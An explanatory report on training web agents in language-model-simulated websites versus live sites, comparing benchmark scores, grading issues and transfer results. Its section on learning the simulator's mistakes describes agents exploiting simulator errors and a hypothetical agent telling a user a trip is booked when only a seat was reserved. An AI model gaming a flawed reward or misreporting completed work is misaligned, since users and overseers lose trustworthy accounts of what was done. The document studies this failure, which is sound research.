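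A language model can simulate a website. When an agent searches for flights to Lisbon, the model writes a plausible list of results, and when the agent clicks on the third flight, it writes a page of details. A developer can add a declined card or a cancelled flight by asking the model for one, without programming a site.

A simulated website may have no database behind its pages. The model generating the pages then has to keep details consistent, such as a flight's €140 price and 9:15 departure, and it may let the agent pay for a hotel that was full two pages earlier. It can also misrepresent how travel sites work, for example by confirming a booking without asking for the passenger's name.

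### Scores on copies and on live sites

*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Most agents at the time completed about 30% of the tasks. The best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used GPT-5, scored 42.3%. In June 2026 Awadallah and colleagues reported 83.4% for an agent built on GPT-5.4, and 72.3% for their own model with 27 billion parameters. Stronger models have come out since, so the best agents can probably do better now.

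*WebForge* (2026) reports that GPT-4 originally completed 14.41% of tasks on WebArena's copied sites, while people completed 78.24%. In October 2026, Xie and colleagues reported that a trained model with 9 billion parameters scored 34.1% on REAL and 29.7% on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena. This model is much weaker than GPT-5.4, so its scores don't show that copies are harder than live sites.

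Even with the same model, scores can differ for reasons unrelated to fidelity. GPT-4o scored 14.3% on WebArena in one paper and 31.5% on WebArena-Lite, a subset of its tasks, in another. Both tests use copied sites, so the choice of tasks and the software around the model probably explain much of the difference. That software also affects scores on live sites, as on Online-Mind2Web, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% with one control program and 40.0% with another that cost more than six times as much to run.

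Some tasks suit only copied sites or only live ones. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses copies for tasks such as collecting large amounts of information from product pages, because live listings and review counts keep changing. Live tests also have to avoid real purchases, and their tasks go out of date. *WebForge* cites a finding that 12% of a sample of live tasks expired within a year. Unless someone replaces the expired tasks, even a perfect agent can score at most 88% on that sample.

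Sites that block automated visitors cause a similar problem. Chae and colleagues removed the affected tasks from Online-Mind2Web, leaving 220 of 300. Their best agent completed 24.5% of the remaining tasks, but its score would have been 18% if they had counted the 80 removed tasks as failures. Awadallah and colleagues retried blocked tasks through a different connection and updated expired tasks, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

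How answers are graded can change a score more than training does. Xie and colleagues' model scored 20.8% on WebArena-Verified tasks that ask for information before training and 12.0% after. When they regraded the trained model's answers without penalizing data-format errors, the score was 32.3%. They didn't regrade the untrained model's answers, so it isn't clear whether training made the model better or worse at finding information.

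On a copied site, a program can check the database to see whether a task succeeded. On a live site, graders usually have to rely on screenshots and a language model's judgement, and in one study that *WebForge* cites, GPT-4o agreed with people only 68% of the time. Programs also make mistakes. Human reviewers found that only 76% of the automatic checks on Chae and colleagues' copies judged success correctly, and most of the errors occurred because the data changed when a site was reset. *WAREX* used a language-model grader for REAL because it was more accurate than the fixed program.

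### What carries over from copies to live sites

Practice on copies improves performance on live sites. Fan and colleagues trained a small model only on their offline sites, then tested it with 30 tasks on each of the live sites of Amazon, Airbnb and Booking. It completed 53.4% of the tasks, up from 20.4% before training. On Booking alone, its completion rate rose from 20.1% to 53.3%.

Their results also show that models with similar scores on copied sites can perform very differently on live ones. A rival model, trained on human demonstrations, completed 68.2% of the action tasks on the offline copies, compared with 71.8% for the new model, but only 37.0% on the live sites. With 90 live tasks, each live average has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, but the gap between the two models was still much wider on the live sites than on the copies.

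Awadallah and colleagues built copies of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub, trained a model on demonstrations from the copies, and tested it on the original sites. It completed 83.4% of tasks, compared with 73.4% for a model that had a little training on unrelated sites. The training transferred even though the live sites had advertisements, delays and different layouts. But the first model also had more training in total, which may account for part of the ten-point gain.

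Chae and colleagues tested whether training transfers to unfamiliar sites by excluding the test sites from training. Success on live tasks rose from 13.2% to 20.5% for one small model and from 11.4% to 24.5% for another. Training the second model on a large collection of existing demonstrations worked almost as well (24.1%), although some of those demonstrations overlapped with the test.

### DreamGym: practice in a simulated web

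In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained agents in DreamGym, where a language model simulates the environment and supplies the reward. This model first learns from records of real attempts, in which another model has explained why each action had its result. The simulating model works with short text descriptions, such as a list of the buttons and products on a page, instead of the page's code.

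At each step, the simulating model receives the task, the history of the attempt, the agent's latest action and a few similar steps from a store of past attempts. It reasons about what should happen, then writes the next state and the reward. The reward is 1 if the agent finishes the task and 0 otherwise. The store starts with real records and grows as simulated attempts are added, so a mistake in one attempt could reappear in later ones.

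DreamGym chooses tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. If a share p of its attempts at a task succeed, the value of practising that task is

p(1 − p)

With four successes in eight attempts, the value is 0.25, the highest possible. With one success it is 0.11, and with none or eight it is 0. The model then writes variations of the tasks with the highest values. If an agent succeeds at booking a direct flight about half the time, its next task might be to book one with a stopover.

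The table shows the range of success rates for three small models trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. WebShop is an imitation shop, and ALFWorld is a simulated household. A "real" step is one taken in the benchmark's own environment, so none of these tests took place on a live site.

| Test | 80,000 real steps | Simulated steps only | Simulated steps, then 5,000 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
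| WebShop | 62–66% | 59–68% | 71–75% |
| ALFWorld | 65–80% | 62–71% | 65–82% |
| WebArena-Lite | 6–7% | 9–13% | 10–14% |

On WebShop, simulated practice alone did about as well as 80,000 real steps, and adding 5,000 real steps to the simulated practice gave better results than either. On ALFWorld, simulated practice alone did somewhat worse. The relative gain was largest on WebArena-Lite, but success rates there were low. The paper's text describes rates above 30%, which its table contradicts. WebArena is also slow and hard to reset, so the result may reflect the difficulty of training there more than the quality of the simulation.

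Chen and colleagues report that DreamGym needed between a fifth and a third of the training time of reinforcement learning in WebArena, counting both the agent's attempts and the computing. This is the closest they come to comparing the two methods with equal resources. Training on "simulated steps only" still relied on real data, because the simulating model had learned from real records.

### DynaWeb: shorter simulations and more real data

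In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach and also tested their agent on live sites. Their simulating model, trained on recorded website visits, predicts what an action will change on a page, then applies the change to the page's text. When a simulated attempt ends, a model gives a reward of 1 if it judges that the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise.

The tasks come from a collection of recorded attempts. A simulation can start from any point in a recording, so an agent can practise filling in a payment form without first finding a flight. Each simulation lasts at most five steps. Half of the training attempts are recordings of successful real attempts, but the agent never acts on the live web during training.

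On WebArena's hosted sites, the trained agent succeeded in 31.0% of tasks, compared with 15.8% for the agent it started from and 26.7% for the best rival method. Across 13 live sites, none of them for travel booking, it averaged 35.4%, up from about 28.5%.

The limit of five steps keeps errors from accumulating. About 36% of the actions in the test data led to a new page, and the simulating model got about 12% of those pages completely wrong, or about one wrong page in every 23 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 20% in five steps and 59% in twenty. Agents did best after training on simulations of four or five steps. Shorter simulations didn't teach them to link enough actions together, and longer ones contained too many errors. A whole booking would usually take more than five steps. In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on more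 than a million real interactions and report simulations of over 30 steps.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

The main worry is that an agent learns actions that work only because the simulation is wrong, much as a controller can exploit the errors in a digital twin. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) provides the clearest evidence. An agent completed 97% of ALFWorld tasks when an ordinary language model simulated the household, but when the researchers repeated the same actions in the original environment, only 3% of the attempts succeeded. The model had allowed impossible actions and kept its later responses consistent with them, so nothing in the simulation revealed the error. With a simulator built from recorded interactions, 88% of attempts succeeded in the simulation and 85% in the original environment.

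This experiment measured the simulators and didn't train an agent. Replaying fixed actions also gave the agent no chance to respond when something went wrong. The same agent completed 93% of tasks when it worked directly in the original environment.

A simulator's mistake is less likely to do lasting damage if the real site reveals it. If a simulator accepts a booking without a passport number, an agent may learn to leave the number out, but a live site will show an error message and the agent can fill in the missing field. If the simulator treats a reserved seat as a paid ticket, the agent may learn to stop before paying and tell the user that the trip is booked, with no error message to correct it. Simulators can also be too strict. *GlobeBench* (2026) cites cases where a simulator applied a nonexistent rule and blocked an action that the real environment would have allowed, which could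 teach an agent to avoid something useful.

Training can also make an agent rely on patterns specific to a simulator. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), agents practised with a simulated user. When the user's replies were very predictable, the agents earned more reward but became worse at the real task. More varied replies reduced the problem.

Chen and colleagues reply that practice needs varied and informative situations in which actions have sensible consequences, not a perfect copy of reality. An agent can learn to check dates, compare options and go back after a wrong click on a site that looks nothing like the real one. In their tests, agents trained on simulated shopping did better on WebArena than agents trained on WebArena demonstrations, and the reverse was also true. The benefit dropped sharply when agents moved from websites to the simulated household. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026)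 describes a system that did better after training on a simulated set of office tasks than after training on the original, possibly because the simulator's feedback was more consistent.

Experiments that vary the simulator's quality show that it is hard to get a simulator to respond sensibly to an agent's actions without training it. When Ding and colleagues replaced their trained simulator with the same language model before it was trained as a simulator, the agent's success rate fell from 31.0% to 20.9% on WebArena and from 35.4% to 28.6% on live sites. The agent had started at almost exactly 28.6% on live sites, so practice with the untrained simulator brought no measurable benefit there, even though half the training attempts were real recordings.

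In DreamGym, removing the simulator's reasoning step lowered the agents' success rate from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena-Lite. A smaller simulating model also produced weaker agents, but it improved with more real records.

The two projects' results differ on how much real data the agent itself needs. Ding and colleagues' agents got worse when trained only on simulated attempts, and improved substantially once about 40% of the attempts were real. DreamGym's agents learned well from simulated attempts alone. One possible reason is that DreamGym's simulator looks up similar past steps before it responds. Another is that Ding and colleagues started with an agent already trained on real demonstrations, which poor simulated attempts could more easily make worse.

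### Offline against live training

Few experiments directly compare live and offline training. *OpenWebRL* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning on live websites can work. Its 4-billion-parameter agent set a record for open-source systems on live-web tests. Comparing it with agents trained offline would not isolate the effect of the environment, because the agents also differ in models, tasks and computing power.

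Chae and colleagues trained agents on copies of individual WebArena sites and compared them with agents trained by an older method, which uses the original sites and has a language model judge success. The agents trained on the copies improved more. But their tasks had clear answers that a program could check, so better grading may explain the result. WebArena's "original" sites are also hosted copies, without the advertisements, blocking and other users of the live web.

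No laboratory appears to have published a direct comparison of offline and live training for a frontier model. The agents trained in the experiments above had at most 27 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. A frontier model may already have the general skills that small models gain from practice. It would then mainly need to learn the details of real sites, which substitutes often reproduce inaccurately. But it may also recover more easily when a detail is unfamiliar. A laboratory could test this by training two copies of one model with the same kinds of task and the same computing budget, one on live sites and the other offline, and then testing both on live sites that neither had seen.
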